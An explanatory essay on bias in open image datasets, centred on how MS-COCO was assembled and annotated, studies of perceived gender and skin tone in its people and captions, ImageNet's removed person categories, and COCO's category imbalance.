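# Biases in open image datasets such as MS-COCO and the ethics of reusing them for exploratory research

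## How COCO was built and what bias means in an image dataset

Microsoft Common Objects in Context, or COCO, is a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes that researchers use to train and test computer vision systems. The photographs come from Flickr, a photo-sharing website, and paid online workers marked and described what is in them. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) say they wanted objects in ordinary surroundings, half hidden or in the background, because they believed that the recognition systems of the time coped mainly with tidy, centred views. Anyone can download COCO, and people continue to reuse it for new purposes. Whether that reuse is harmless depends partly on what the collection contains, and its makers decided much of that when they built it.

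### Tasks and scores

COCO serves three main tasks. In detection, a system draws a box around each object and names its category. In segmentation, it traces the object's outline pixel by pixel. In captioning, it writes a sentence about the whole picture. COCO's official website also lists challenges from 2016 to 2020 in locating people's joints, labelling materials such as sky and grass, and mapping a person's pixels onto a model of the body.

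An instance is one labelled object in one image, so a photograph of three dogs on a couch contains three dog instances and one couch instance.

Average precision (AP), the usual score for detectors, is higher when a detector ranks its correct boxes above its wrong ones. A box is correct if it overlaps a worker's box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the test images contain two dogs and a detector produces three boxes, of which the most confident is right, the second is wrong and the third is right. When the first dog is found, the one box so far is right, which gives a precision of 1. When the second is found, two of the three boxes are right, which gives 0.67. The AP for dogs is the mean of these two values, or about 83 on a scale of 100. The final score is the mean over all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common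 one. Lin and colleagues accepted an overlap of 0.5. COCO's current score is stricter. According to CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, it averages AP over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a classifier separates two groups. It is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. If a classifier of indoor scenes gives two indoor photographs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two outdoor ones 0.6 and 0.2, the indoor photograph scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Random guessing would give an AUC of about 50%.

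### Choosing the categories

Lin and colleagues compiled 272 candidate categories from three sources: the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset; frequent words for visible things; and the objects that several children aged 4 to 8 named when asked to list everything they saw indoors and outdoors. The researchers then scored each candidate from 1 to 5, considering how common it was, how useful it was for applications and how much it differed from the rest. To reach the final 91 categories, they also balanced the numbers across groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture, dropped categories for which 5,000 instances would be hard to find, and kept all of PASCAL's for compatibility.

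A list made this way reflects what is familiar to the people making it. All ten authors worked at American universities or companies, and the objects a child can name depend on the child's home and neighborhood. A type of stove or cart that is common elsewhere could be left off the list, and collecting more photographs later would not add it as a category.

The 2014 release left out 11 of the 91 categories. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were too numerous to outline; mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were too ambiguous; plates and desks were too easy to confuse with bowls and dining tables; and blenders and hair brushes were too scarce. These objects still appear in the photographs without outlines, so a detector trained on COCO learns to treat them as background. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) had already warned that a dataset defines a car partly through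 its examples of what is not a car. If those examples sample the rest of the world badly, the dataset has what they call negative set bias.

### Searching Flickr

The team chose Flickr because it tends to have fewer iconic images, which show one large, centred object in its standard view, like the typical result of a search for "dog". To avoid these, the team searched for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", and for objects together with one of 40 types of scene, half of them indoor. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then removed iconic and invalid images from grids of 128 candidates. When a category rarely appeared alongside others, the team searched for it alone and had workers filter the results in a similar way.

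Images from Flickr show what its users chose to photograph, upload and tag. People who use other sites, or who tag in a language the searchers did not use, are likely to be scarce in the dataset.

Searching by pairs also affects, less obviously, how often objects occur together in the dataset. If dogs and cars share many COCO photographs, part of the reason is that somebody searched for both words, so the rate is weak evidence of how often dogs and cars meet in ordinary life. Removing iconic pictures also makes the scenes busier. COCO averages 7.7 instances and 3.5 categories per image, while PASCAL and ImageNet (a much larger collection of images sorted by category) average no more than about 3 instances and fewer than 2 categories. The team wanted hard examples and got them, but the resulting sample is a poor guide to how people usually compose a photograph.

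They also took at most five photographs that any one photographer had taken within a short time. This limit keeps a single event, such as a birthday party, from filling a category, but a prolific user can still contribute photographs from many different days. It therefore does more to reduce near-duplicates than to increase variety among photographers.

### Labelling and describing

Workers checked each image for 11 groups of categories, such as animals and vehicles, because asking 91 yes-or-no questions about every image would have cost too much. When a group was present, they dragged an icon for each category they saw onto one example of it. Eight workers did this for each image, and a category counted as present if any one of them marked it. Eight workers also placed crosses on up to ten instances of each category.

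If each worker has at least an even chance of noticing an object, and workers miss things independently, the chance that all eight miss it is at most 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. But when an object is unfamiliar to most of them, they miss it together, and extra workers help little. People can also disagree about whether an object is present, as seven of COCO's authors often did when they labelled images themselves. The resulting dataset then depends on how many annotators must agree. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, recount how researchers rebuilt ImageNet by its documented procedure and found that different thresholds of agreement produced very different datasets. COCO's threshold of one vote in eight is about as low as possible, though later stages removed false positives.

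Outlining 1,000 objects took over 22 hours, so only one worker traced each instance. Workers first had to pass a training task, and about one in three did. Three others then judged each outline; if any of them objected, two more looked, and the outline needed four favourable votes out of five. These checks catch careless work but are less effective against habits that workers share, such as whether they count a backpack as part of the person wearing it, because the judges may share them too. In dense scenes, workers traced 10 to 15 instances of a category and painted the rest as a single "crowd" region, which the scoring ignores. Counts of people taken from COCO's outlines will therefore be too low for stadiums and busy markets.

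Captions were the last annotations added, with five per image. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, told writers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, and to leave out unimportant details, proper names, imagined speech and anything in the past or future. Writers decided for themselves what was important. They nearly always mention an elephant if there is one, but they use a word like "bright" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues model this with one number, p, the probability that a writer uses a word when the thing it names is in the picture. If writers act independently, all five captions omit the word with probability (1 − p)⁵. For a word that one writer in ten would use, this is 59%, so a word's absence from the captions is weak evidence that the thing is absent from the image. The value of p may also depend on who is in the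 picture, which is how captions come to describe people unequally.

Annotators write different text about an image when they are given different instructions. COCO's captions mostly describe the visible objects. For *HL Dataset* (2023), annotators were shown 14,997 COCO images containing people and asked where the picture was taken, what the subject was doing and why, and they answered from their own interpretation.

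The effort took over 70,000 worker hours. Lin and colleagues report 2.5 million labelled instances, but the FMI Data Index's catalogue entry, *COCO*, lists 1.5 million, across 80 categories and over 200,000 annotated images. The figures differ partly because COCO's makers keep the labels of the test images private.

### Four complaints under one name

"Bias" can refer to any of these effects, and the word covers at least four different complaints.

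Bias sometimes means a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it currently is. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) classify this as statistical bias in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. ImageNet is a standard example. Suresh and Guttag (2019) note in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that about 45% of its images come from the United States and 1% from China.

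A sample can also match the world and still record an arrangement that people object to. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias, and Suresh and Guttag call it historical bias. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned women at that rate would be accurate, but whether it should do so is a question about values. Representation bias, in the sense that some groups of people, places or things appear far more often than others, can therefore exist without any sampling error. It can still do damage, because a group that makes up 5% of an accurate sample may give a model too few examples to learn from.

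Annotation bias is a fault in the labels, in which workers describe comparable images differently depending on who or what is in them. Unequal error occurs when a trained model makes more mistakes about one group than about another. It is a property of the model rather than the data, although the data often cause it.

Suresh and Guttag use two imaginary engineers to show why the differences matter. One builds a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds photographs of women and the gap narrows. Her colleague trains a model on human ratings of job candidates to predict their suitability. The model rarely favours women, and adding more women to the data changes nothing. More data helped the smile detector because it had been trained on too few women. It didn't help the hiring model because the ratings were a poor measure of actual qualification, and the added ratings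 had the same flaw.

An invented set of 100 kitchen photographs illustrates these distinctions. Each photograph shows one adult, and 70 of the adults are women.

Whether the sample differs from the world depends on whether we compare it with home or restaurant kitchens, in which country, and whether we weight by hours spent there or by households. Suppose the right comparison is time spent in home kitchens, and women account for 55% of it. Then photographers, uploaders or search terms have added 15 points to reach the sample's 70%, and better sampling could remove them. If the true figure is 70%, the sampling is faultless, and the objection is either to how households divide the work or to building a system that repeats the division. The photographs look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the dataset alone which one we have. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes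 the general point that unrepresentative data can contain correlations very similar to those an unequal society produces.

The 70-to-30 count we began with can't show whether the labels are biased or whether a model makes more mistakes on one group. To check the labels, researchers can show workers matched photographs of a man and a woman at a stove. If the workers write "cooking" for her and "standing in a kitchen" for him, there is annotation bias, and it would be there even if the set held 50 of each. To find unequal error, researchers have to train a model and count its mistakes for each group. The model might recognise cooking in 90% of the photographs of women and 70% of those of men. The test needs enough photographs of men to measure this gap, because with only 30 in the whole set, a few unusual pictures could create it or hide it.

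### Telling datasets apart

Comparing a dataset with the world requires a second set of images to represent the world, and that set may be biased too. Torralba and Efros raised this problem and compared datasets with one another instead. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets and trained a simple classifier to guess which dataset an image came from. If all twelve had sampled the same visual world fairly, the classifier should have done little better than chance. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The differences remained when the images were cropped to show only cars, which was possible for five of the datasets. The classifier was then right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars in Caltech-101 tended to be shown from the side, and those in ImageNet tended to be racing cars.

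Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three far larger collections: YFCC, which also comes from Flickr; CC, captioned images from across the internet; and DataComp, from a public archive of web pages. After training on a million images from each, their network named the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three datasets. A network could memorise small versions of these, but it did no better than chance on new images.

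The network may recognise content, or it may recognise traces of how each collection processed its files. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, where accuracy was still 68.4%, and concluded that the network used more than such traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this because the collections hold images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common format leaves traces. When they gave trained models 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size typical of DataComp, the models assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Models trained only on the difference between each image and a shrunk and restored copy reached 88 to 89% accuracy, higher than with the photographs themselves. When an algorithm grouped the images by content, without information about their sources, the groups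 matched the sources only 47% of the time.

This is strong evidence that 84.7% overstates the difference in content, but some difference remains. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) gave a model only a one-sentence, machine-written caption of each image, and it still named the source 63.8% of the time. Grouping images by content probably understates the difference. If one collection is 60% kitchens and another is 40%, an algorithm will put the kitchens in one group and everything else in the other, and the groups will barely reflect the difference between the collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves found themes among the images that their method matched correctly: people and interiors in CC, product pictures in DataComp, and outdoor views in YFCC.

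Even a perfect version of the game would detect only differences between collections. If all three neglect the same villages, a classifier can't use that neglect to tell them apart. Liu and He distinguish dataset bias from social bias for a related reason. A dataset of indoor furniture is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world.

Torralba and Efros also tested datasets by training a detector on one and trying it on another. Lin and colleagues did this with COCO and PASCAL, using the same detector design and the 20 categories the two share. The scores are average precision (AP).

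| Trained on | Tested on PASCAL | Tested on COCO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 29.6 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| COCO | 26.8 | 19.1 | 7.7 |

Both detectors score higher on PASCAL than on COCO, by 12.7 points for the one trained on PASCAL and 7.7 points for the one trained on COCO. Suppose that PASCAL is easier by D points and that training on the same dataset as the test adds H points. Then D + H = 12.7 and D − H = 7.7, so D = 10.2 and H = 2.5. Most of each difference therefore comes from the difficulty of COCO's cluttered scenes. The modest advantage of training and testing on the same dataset shows that the two datasets differ, but it gives no reason to think that either represents the world more accurately, so the smaller difference is not evidence that COCO is less biased.

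Lin and colleagues concluded, more hopefully, that models trained on COCO can generalise better to easier datasets given more training data. Their detector was too simple to test this well. They suggest that hard examples may act as noise for a model that cannot capture so much variation. For the category "person", the detector trained on PASCAL scored higher than the one trained on COCO even on COCO's own images, by 17.5 to 15.9. Those scores pool everyone in the photographs, because COCO has one category for people and no labels for sex, age or skin tone. Someone has to add those labels to find out which groups of people a detector misses.

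## How people are represented and described in COCO

*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) adds some of the labels that COCO lacks, covering the perceived gender and skin tone of 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO photographs. An ethics board approved the work before the labels were collected. Researchers can use them to count who appears in COCO and compare how caption writers describe different groups.

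### Labelling 28,315 people

The team started with the 40,504 images in COCO's 2014 validation set, which researchers hold out from training to check their models. They excluded anyone whose bounding box covered fewer than 5,500 pixels (about 74 by 74), because such small figures are hard to judge. Mechanical Turk workers saw each remaining person marked with a box in the photograph. They chose male or female, and a skin type from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest) on the Fitzpatrick scale, which comes from dermatology. They could answer "unsure" to either question. Three workers labelled each person, and the team used the majority answer.

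Only workers with over 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% acceptance rate could take part. Each batch of 50 images included five test images from a pool of 57, and the team accepted only workers who labelled these correctly. Five people had already agreed on the gender and skin tone (light or dark) of the person in each test image. Images that five people agree on are easy, so the test screens out careless workers but is a poor measure of how well the rest handle difficult cases.

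Of the workers who gave their race and gender, 77.1% were white and 63.2% were male. Workers' racial background did not appear to affect their skin-type labels. If it had, workers from different groups should have disagreed more than workers from the same group, but two workers of the same racial group differed by 0.870 points on average over a person's skin type, and two from different groups by 0.857. This comparison can't reveal a habit that all the workers share. The average disagreement is also quite large, at nearly one step on a six-step scale.

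### Who appears

| Label | Share of people | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Female | 23.7% | 21.0% |
| Lighter skin (types 1 to 3) | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| Darker skin (types 4 to 6) | 8.1% | 7.0% |

In COCO, men are twice as common as women, and lighter-skinned people are 7.5 times as common as darker-skinned people. Counting images instead of people raises the skin-tone ratio to 9.2. Zhao and colleagues usually gave an image the label of its largest person because they assumed that captions mainly describe that person.

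Only 226 images, or 1.4%, show darker-skinned women. Women appear in 20.6% of the images of darker-skinned people and 25.7% of the images of lighter-skinned people. At the higher rate, there would be about 282 images of darker-skinned women, so most of the shortage comes from the separate skews toward men and lighter-skinned people, and a smaller part from the combination of the two. A group this small makes it hard to measure a model's performance precisely. If a model failed on 20% of the 226 images, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 25%.

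About 31% of the people have no skin label, because the workers were unsure or could not agree. Even if all of them had darker skin, lighter-skinned people would still outnumber darker-skinned people by 61% to 39%. The male majority is less certain, because women would slightly outnumber men if everyone without a gender label were a woman.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Learn One Query*, labelled gender and apparent age across COCO's roughly 200,000 annotated images, again leaving out very small figures, and named the result COCO-UniHuman. Their trained annotators saw each body cropped out of its photograph. The labels gave a male-to-female ratio of about 65:35, close to the 67:33 calculated from Zhao and colleagues' figures. The two studies used different annotators and showed them different amounts of the scene, so the habits of one group are unlikely to explain the imbalance.

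To label age, Jin and colleagues first had ten annotators vote on one of six groups, from "baby" to "elderly". Ten annotators then estimated an age in years, and the team dropped outliers and took the average. The ages run from 1 to 84 but are mostly between 25 and 35, which the team attributes to COCO's images coming from public internet collections. In a trial on 500 pictures, 80.9% of the estimates made from whole bodies fell within five years of the annotators' average, compared with 75.3% of those made from faces. These figures show only how closely the annotators agreed, because nobody checked their estimates against real ages.

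### What a perceived label measures

The figure of 7.5 depends heavily on where Zhao and colleagues divided lighter from darker skin, which was between types 3 and 4. In *Fairness is in the details* (2025), three non-experts who labelled faces on the same scale rarely all agreed on types 3 and 4, and the researchers merged the two.

The ratio of 7.5 lighter-skinned people to each darker-skinned person is much less precise than it looks, because many people are near the line between the two groups. About 69% of people have a lighter or darker label. Types 1 and 2 make up 46.9% of people and types 5 and 6 make up 3.6%, which leaves about 19% in types 3 and 4, on either side of the line. If everyone labelled type 3 belonged with the darker group, the ratio would fall to about 2. If everyone labelled type 4 belonged with the lighter group, it would rise to about 18. Both assumptions are extreme,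 and lighter-skinned people remain the majority under either.

*AI-Face* (2024), a dataset of computer-generated faces, uses the newer Monk scale because the Fitzpatrick scale was made to predict sunburn, separates dark skin tones poorly and has proved unreliable for labelling images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tried skin tone as a demographic label for generated pictures and found the estimates highly sensitive to light and shading. Workers judging COCO's photographs, many of them taken outdoors or at night, face a similar difficulty.

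Skin tone would be an imperfect stand-in for race even if it were measured perfectly. Zhao and colleagues chose it because it is the most visible aspect of race, and they acknowledge that it misses how people identify themselves. A man from southern India and a man from Ghana may get the same skin type, and two sisters may get different ones.

Gender labels are similarly limited, because the hair, clothes and build visible in a photograph may not match the person's gender identity. The form offered only two genders, so the closest available label for a non-binary person was "unsure". Workers disagreed most often about children, people with hidden faces and people who did not fit a stereotype, such as women with short hair. When they could not agree, the person got no gender label. The people labelled "female" in COCO are therefore mostly women who look as the workers expected, and a study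 that uses these labels to compare men with women may overstate how different they look.

According to the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), most demographic labels in vision datasets are proxies of this kind, because the people in the pictures rarely supply their own. A stranger's guess is a poor substitute for asking people if we want to know how many women or Black people are in COCO. But perceived appearance is close to what we should measure when studying whether caption writers treat people differently because of how they look, since the writers were strangers too.

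Researchers still rely on the 2021 labels. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses them to test versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label perceived gender and race or ethnicity across a far larger, web-scale dataset. They drew over 276 million boxes and again found demographic imbalances. Although software produced these labels, they are still judgements of appearance.

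### When caption writers guess gender

An easier way to get gender labels is to take them from the captions. Earlier studies of COCO marked an image as male or female if any of its captions contained "man" or "woman", and discarded images whose captions contained both. Zhao and colleagues compared this rule with their own labels on the 5,413 images to which it assigned a gender. The rule matched their labels on 66.3% of the images and contradicted them on 1.4%. They could not reliably assign one gender to the other 32.3%, for instance because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women.

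When the rule and the workers both gave a gender, they agreed 98% of the time, so the rule rarely labels a woman as a man. Its main fault is that it assigns a gender to images that do not support one. It also misses most of the usable images, correctly labeling only 3,591 of the 10,780 to which the workers gave a single gender. Adding words such as "boy" and "lady" helped, but no version was both accurate and complete.

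Caption writers sometimes guess a person's gender. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) gives the example of a blurred figure doing a wheelie on a motorcycle. The image doesn't show the rider's gender, yet three of the five captions mention a man. For someone asleep under a blanket, three of the five mention a woman or a girl. Sometimes the guesses conflict, as with a distant snowboarder whom two writers call a woman and two call a man. Such conflicts at least show that the gender is unclear, but when the writers share a stereotype, their captions agree, and someone who reads only the text can't tell that they guessed.

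Bhargava also counted images in COCO's 2017 training set whose captions disagree about a person's gender, using only pictures whose captions all describe one person. In 77 images, four writers used a female word and one used a male word. In 47, four used a male word and one a female word. If the four are right, writers mistook women for men more often than the reverse, even though COCO contains far more men. About 3,000 images have five female captions and about 5,000 have five male ones, so there were roughly 2.5 mistakes for every 100 clear images of women and 0.9 for every 100 of men. Bhargava suggests that the writers had come to expect men. The numbers are small, and the four may also be guessing when a person's gender is hidden.

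Writers were also more likely to use a neutral word, such as "person", for a man than for a woman. Among images where at least four captions use a male word and none uses a female one, 39% have one neutral caption, compared with 31% of the equivalent images of women. Bhargava interprets this as writers mentioning gender more deliberately when they see a woman. Another possible explanation is that writers tend to assume a helmeted or distant figure is a man. The "male" images would then include more people whose gender is hard to see, and some writers would choose a neutral word for them.

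Some researchers now use pictures in which a person's gender is unclear as a test. *BioPro* (2025) takes 3,410 COCO images labeled "unsure" and measures how often captions from LLaVA, an openly available model that can describe pictures, contain a gendered word. Such a word is usually a guess. COCO's own captions would be a poor reference for this test, because the people who wrote them often guessed too.

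### When caption writers mention race

Zhao and colleagues searched the captions of COCO's 2014 training images for racial and ethnic terms such as "Asian", "Hispanic" and "Caucasian", and checked ambiguous terms such as "white" and "black" by hand. Caption writers used a racial term for 0.54% of the people who appear Black and 0.03% of those who appear white, a ratio of 18 to 1. These rates are estimates because the training images have no skin labels, so the team assumed that they contain the same mix of people as the validation images.

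In 26.9% of the cases where a writer called someone white, the same caption also mentioned a person of another race. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that writers treat white as the norm and mention race when someone departs from it or when they need to tell two people apart. The pattern fits that explanation well, but the difference is in something writers rarely do, since more than 99% of mentions of Black people include no racial term.

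A search for words on a profanity list found 1,691 matches, in 0.40% of the captions. The total is rough because the search didn't account for how writers meant the words, but Zhao and colleagues confirm that the matches include racial slurs and homophobic and sexist language, which stay in the training data unless researchers filter the captions.

Subtler differences in wording are harder to attribute to bias among the caption writers, because the photographs of the two groups also differ. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes appear with lighter-skinned people over 13 times as often as with darker-skinned people, although there are only about seven times as many images of lighter-skinned people. Darker-skinned people appear more often outdoors and near vehicles, and tend to be further from the centre of the picture.

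To control for this, Zhao and colleagues matched photographs by content. They used COCO's outlines to cover every person with a patch of the image's average colour, so that skin could not affect the match. A neural network turned each covered image into a list of numbers describing its content, and the team paired each image from the darker-skinned group with one from the lighter-skinned group that had similar numbers. They kept the most similar 40% of pairs, which left 876 images. As a check, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups of covered images apart. Its AUC was 44.7%, with a margin of 9.3 points, so it did no better than guessing.

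Classifiers could still distinguish captions of lighter-skinned people from those of darker-skinned people. One that used a numerical summary of each caption's meaning reached an AUC of 68.9%. Another, which used only the presence or absence of 100 common words, with racial terms removed, reached 61.8%. The team also scored each caption's emotional tone with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Captions of lighter-skinned people averaged 0.073 and those of darker-skinned people 0.059. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.005) but less than 1% of the scale's width, and both averages fall just inside the range that VADER counts as positive.

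The matching controls for the surroundings much better than for the people, so it is not enough to show that writers describe identical scenes differently because of skin tone. Covering a person hides their expression, clothes and age, all of which a fair writer might mention. If more people were smiling in one group, the tone of the captions would differ even if the writers were unbiased.

Gender could also explain part of the difference between the matched captions. In COCO, 65.1% of images of darker-skinned people show men, compared with 52.8% of images of lighter-skinned people. If the matched images keep those proportions, a classifier given only the person's gender would reach an AUC of about 56%, roughly halfway between chance and the 61.8% for common words. Matching pairs on gender as well as scenery would give a cleaner test. Without that test, the racial terms are stronger evidence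 of annotation bias than the matched captions.

### The captioning models of 2021

Zhao and colleagues also trained six captioning models on COCO and compared the quality of their captions for images of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. Their measures included CIDEr and SPICE. CIDEr gives a caption a higher score when it shares more words and phrases with human-written captions for the same image. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relationships that the captions mention, and is less sensitive to exact wording.

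| Model | Overall CIDEr | CIDEr gap (lighter minus darker) | SPICE gap (lighter minus darker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 87.2 | −0.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Att2in | 94.2 | 2.7 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| DiscCap | 71.1 | 0.6 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| AoANet | 116.2 | 1.9 ± 1.6 | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| Oscar | 120.0 | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 0.1 ± 0.3 |

Four of the six models scored slightly higher on CIDEr for images of lighter-skinned people, but none showed a gap on SPICE. The models seem to have identified the contents of the pictures equally well for both groups, but their wording was closer to the human captions for images of lighter-skinned people. The CIDEr gap could arise because the models' captions are less accurate for images of darker-skinned people, or because the human captions for those images vary more and are therefore harder to match. The margins in the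 table reflect only differences between five training runs of each model. The real uncertainty is larger because the results also depend on which 1,096 images of darker-skinned people COCO happens to contain.

Zhao and colleagues concluded from these and other results that newer models were more biased than older ones, but the evidence for a trend is weak. Att2in, one of the three older models, has a larger CIDEr gap than AoANet, which is newer and much better overall. In the test with 100 common words, the captions of Oscar, the best model, were slightly harder to tell apart than those of FC, one of the oldest. The clearest warning sign was the Transformer model's use of rare words for race or culture. It used such terms in 14 captions, and for 10 of those images no human writer had used any. It described one crowded street market as having a Mexican restaurant.

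These systems are now of historical interest, but measures of bias still disagree. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) uses COCO's gender and skin labels to examine 13 captioning models, including LLaVA. On controlled sets of the human captions, two general measures detected no bias, while two that account for the captions' language detected some. Any claim about whether COCO's captions are biased needs to name the measure used.

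### ImageNet's categories of people

COCO labels everyone "person", so the category label itself can't be insulting. ImageNet once sorted people into 2,832 categories taken from WordNet, a database of English words, and some of these were slurs. In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen describe a child in sunglasses whose label includes "failure" and "loser", a young man with a beer labelled an alcoholic, and a woman asleep on a plane labelled a "snob". They argue that nothing in such photographs supports the labels, and that deciding which kinds of people exist and who belongs to each is a political act. To make the point publicly, they trained a program called ImageNet Roulette on these categories and let people upload their own pictures to see how it classified them.

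These labels survived even though ImageNet's makers had paid workers to verify them. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) point to two causes in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. Workers tend to say yes when asked whether an image shows a given thing, and search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, even when the word describes nothing visible. A search for "Bahamian" returns people in traditional costume, workers readily confirm them, and the dataset then represents Bahamians as dressing that way. As with the motorcyclist in COCO, agreement between workers shows only that they share an expectation.

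Yang and colleagues, some of whom had helped to build ImageNet, began their review in 2018, before the essay appeared. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 categories as offensive or, like those for religion and sexual orientation, likely to offend when misapplied. Mechanical Turk workers then rated how easily each of the other 1,239 brought an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored 4 or more. The method has an obvious weakness, which the team acknowledges. "Daughter" scored 5, although nothing visible in a photograph of a woman, apart from her sex, identifies her as a daughter.

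Yang and colleagues also had workers label 13,900 images from 139 of the surviving categories. On average, the workers labeled skin as "dark" in 6.2% of a category's images, but the share reached 66.4% for rappers and 34.5% for basketball players. Darker-skinned people were therefore scarce overall and concentrated in stereotyped roles. COCO's 7.0% is similar, but the two figures are based on different scales and cut-off points. Yang and colleagues chose not to release the labels for individual images, because a wrong label could distress the person in the photograph. Zhao and colleagues offer theirs on request.

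In March 2021, ImageNet announced that it had removed the problem categories from the full dataset (*An Update to the ImageNet Website and Dataset*, 2021). The 1,000 categories that most researchers use did not change, and only three of them describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen had earlier welcomed the planned removal as a first step, but doubted how far such technical fixes could resolve the deeper issues (The Art Newspaper, 2019).

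Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found 25,593 images from the deleted categories still in the dataset under other labels. Some pictures from "cover girl", for example, are now labelled "G-string". Of the 65 models they surveyed, 20 dated from after the release of the cleaned version, and only one of those used it. They also object to the remaining categories. Labels such as "stranger" and "grandma" describe relationships, which a photograph can't establish. They call reading identity from appearance "automated essentialism".

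That objection also applies, though less strongly, to the gender and skin labels that researchers have added to COCO. Zhao and colleagues assign people to groups to find out whether they are treated unequally in captions, and they say openly that the labels record perception, whereas ImageNet's categories were there for models to learn and repeat. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, criticises Crawford and Paglen for treating very different datasets as alike when they vary in origin, purpose and consent. COCO supports his criticism, since its makers never asked workers to sort people by character or nationality.

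Some COCO captions contain demeaning language that people wrote in their own words, so deleting categories would not remove it. Zhao and colleagues recommend removing captions that contain slurs and giving future caption writers clearer instructions, such as not to mention gender or race. However, they also cite earlier studies in which blind people and people with low vision said they want descriptions to include race in some contexts.

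## Category imbalance and missing object labels

COCO's largest category by far is "person". Lin and colleagues counted nearly 270,000 people among the 886,000 instances in the 2014 training and validation images, or about 30%. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), which compares COCO with the larger Open Images dataset, reports 257,253 instances of people in COCO and only 198 of its rarest category, a ratio of about 1,300 to 1. Researchers call such large differences category imbalance. Imbalance tends to make a detector worse at rare objects than at common ones, and COCO's usual score does little to reveal this weakness. Objects that nobody labelled are a separate problem, and they distort both the training and the score.

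### How uneven the counts are

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) lists the counts for all 80 categories in COCO's 2017 validation set, which has 5,000 images. There are 11,004 people, 1,932 cars and 1,791 chairs. The median category has about 265 instances. The rarest are scissors with 36, hair driers with 11 and toasters with 9. The 40 rarest categories combined have 6,406 instances, fewer than the person category alone.

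COCO's makers tried to avoid very small categories, and 82 of their 91 categories had more than 5,000 instances. But they left 11 categories out of the 2014 release, including three that were too numerous to outline, such as hats, and two that were too scarce, such as blenders. The published counts therefore understate how unevenly objects occur in the photographs.

These omissions affect anyone who uses a detector trained on COCO's 80 categories. Such a detector can't report a hat, so its output doesn't show whether a photograph contains one. Because unlisted objects count as background, a detector also loses points for labeling a desk as a dining table. Some newer detectors, such as Grounding DINO, look for whatever objects the user names, including hats. But COCO can't be used to measure how well they find hats, because it has no labels for them.

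Whether uneven counts are a fault depends on what the dataset is for. *REVISE* (2020), which presents a tool for finding bias in image datasets, distinguishes between the aim of reflecting how often objects occur in the world, where a few are very common and most are rare, and the aim of giving each category about the same number of examples. COCO does neither consistently, since its makers searched for chosen categories but took whatever else was in the pictures. Whether a category's count seems low also depends on the comparison group. *REVISE* points out that ovens and refrigerators are below the median for all of COCO's categories but above the average for appliances.

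### What imbalance does in training

A detector scores many regions of each training image for every category. Training adjusts the detector to reduce its loss, a number that rises when the right category gets a low score or a wrong one gets a high score. Training on a region that contains a labelled dog therefore raises the score for "dog" and lowers the scores for the other 79 categories, while training on a region with no labelled object lowers all 80 scores.

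Hair driers account for only 198 of more than 800,000 labelled objects, so during training over 4,000 objects lower the hair drier score for each one that raises it. People make up 30% of the labelled objects, so a small improvement on people usually reduces the loss more than a large improvement on hair driers. When a detection is uncertain, the detector's scores shift towards the frequent categories.

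This drift is often the right response to the data. The validation set has 262 cell phones and 11 hair driers. Suppose a certain blurred, hand-held shape is ten times as common among hair driers as among cell phones. Cell phones are so much more numerous that the shape would still belong to one about 70% of the time, so a detector that labels it "cell phone" will usually be right on COCO. On photographs taken in hair salons, the same label would usually be wrong. Imbalance does the most damage when someone reuses a model on images with different proportions.

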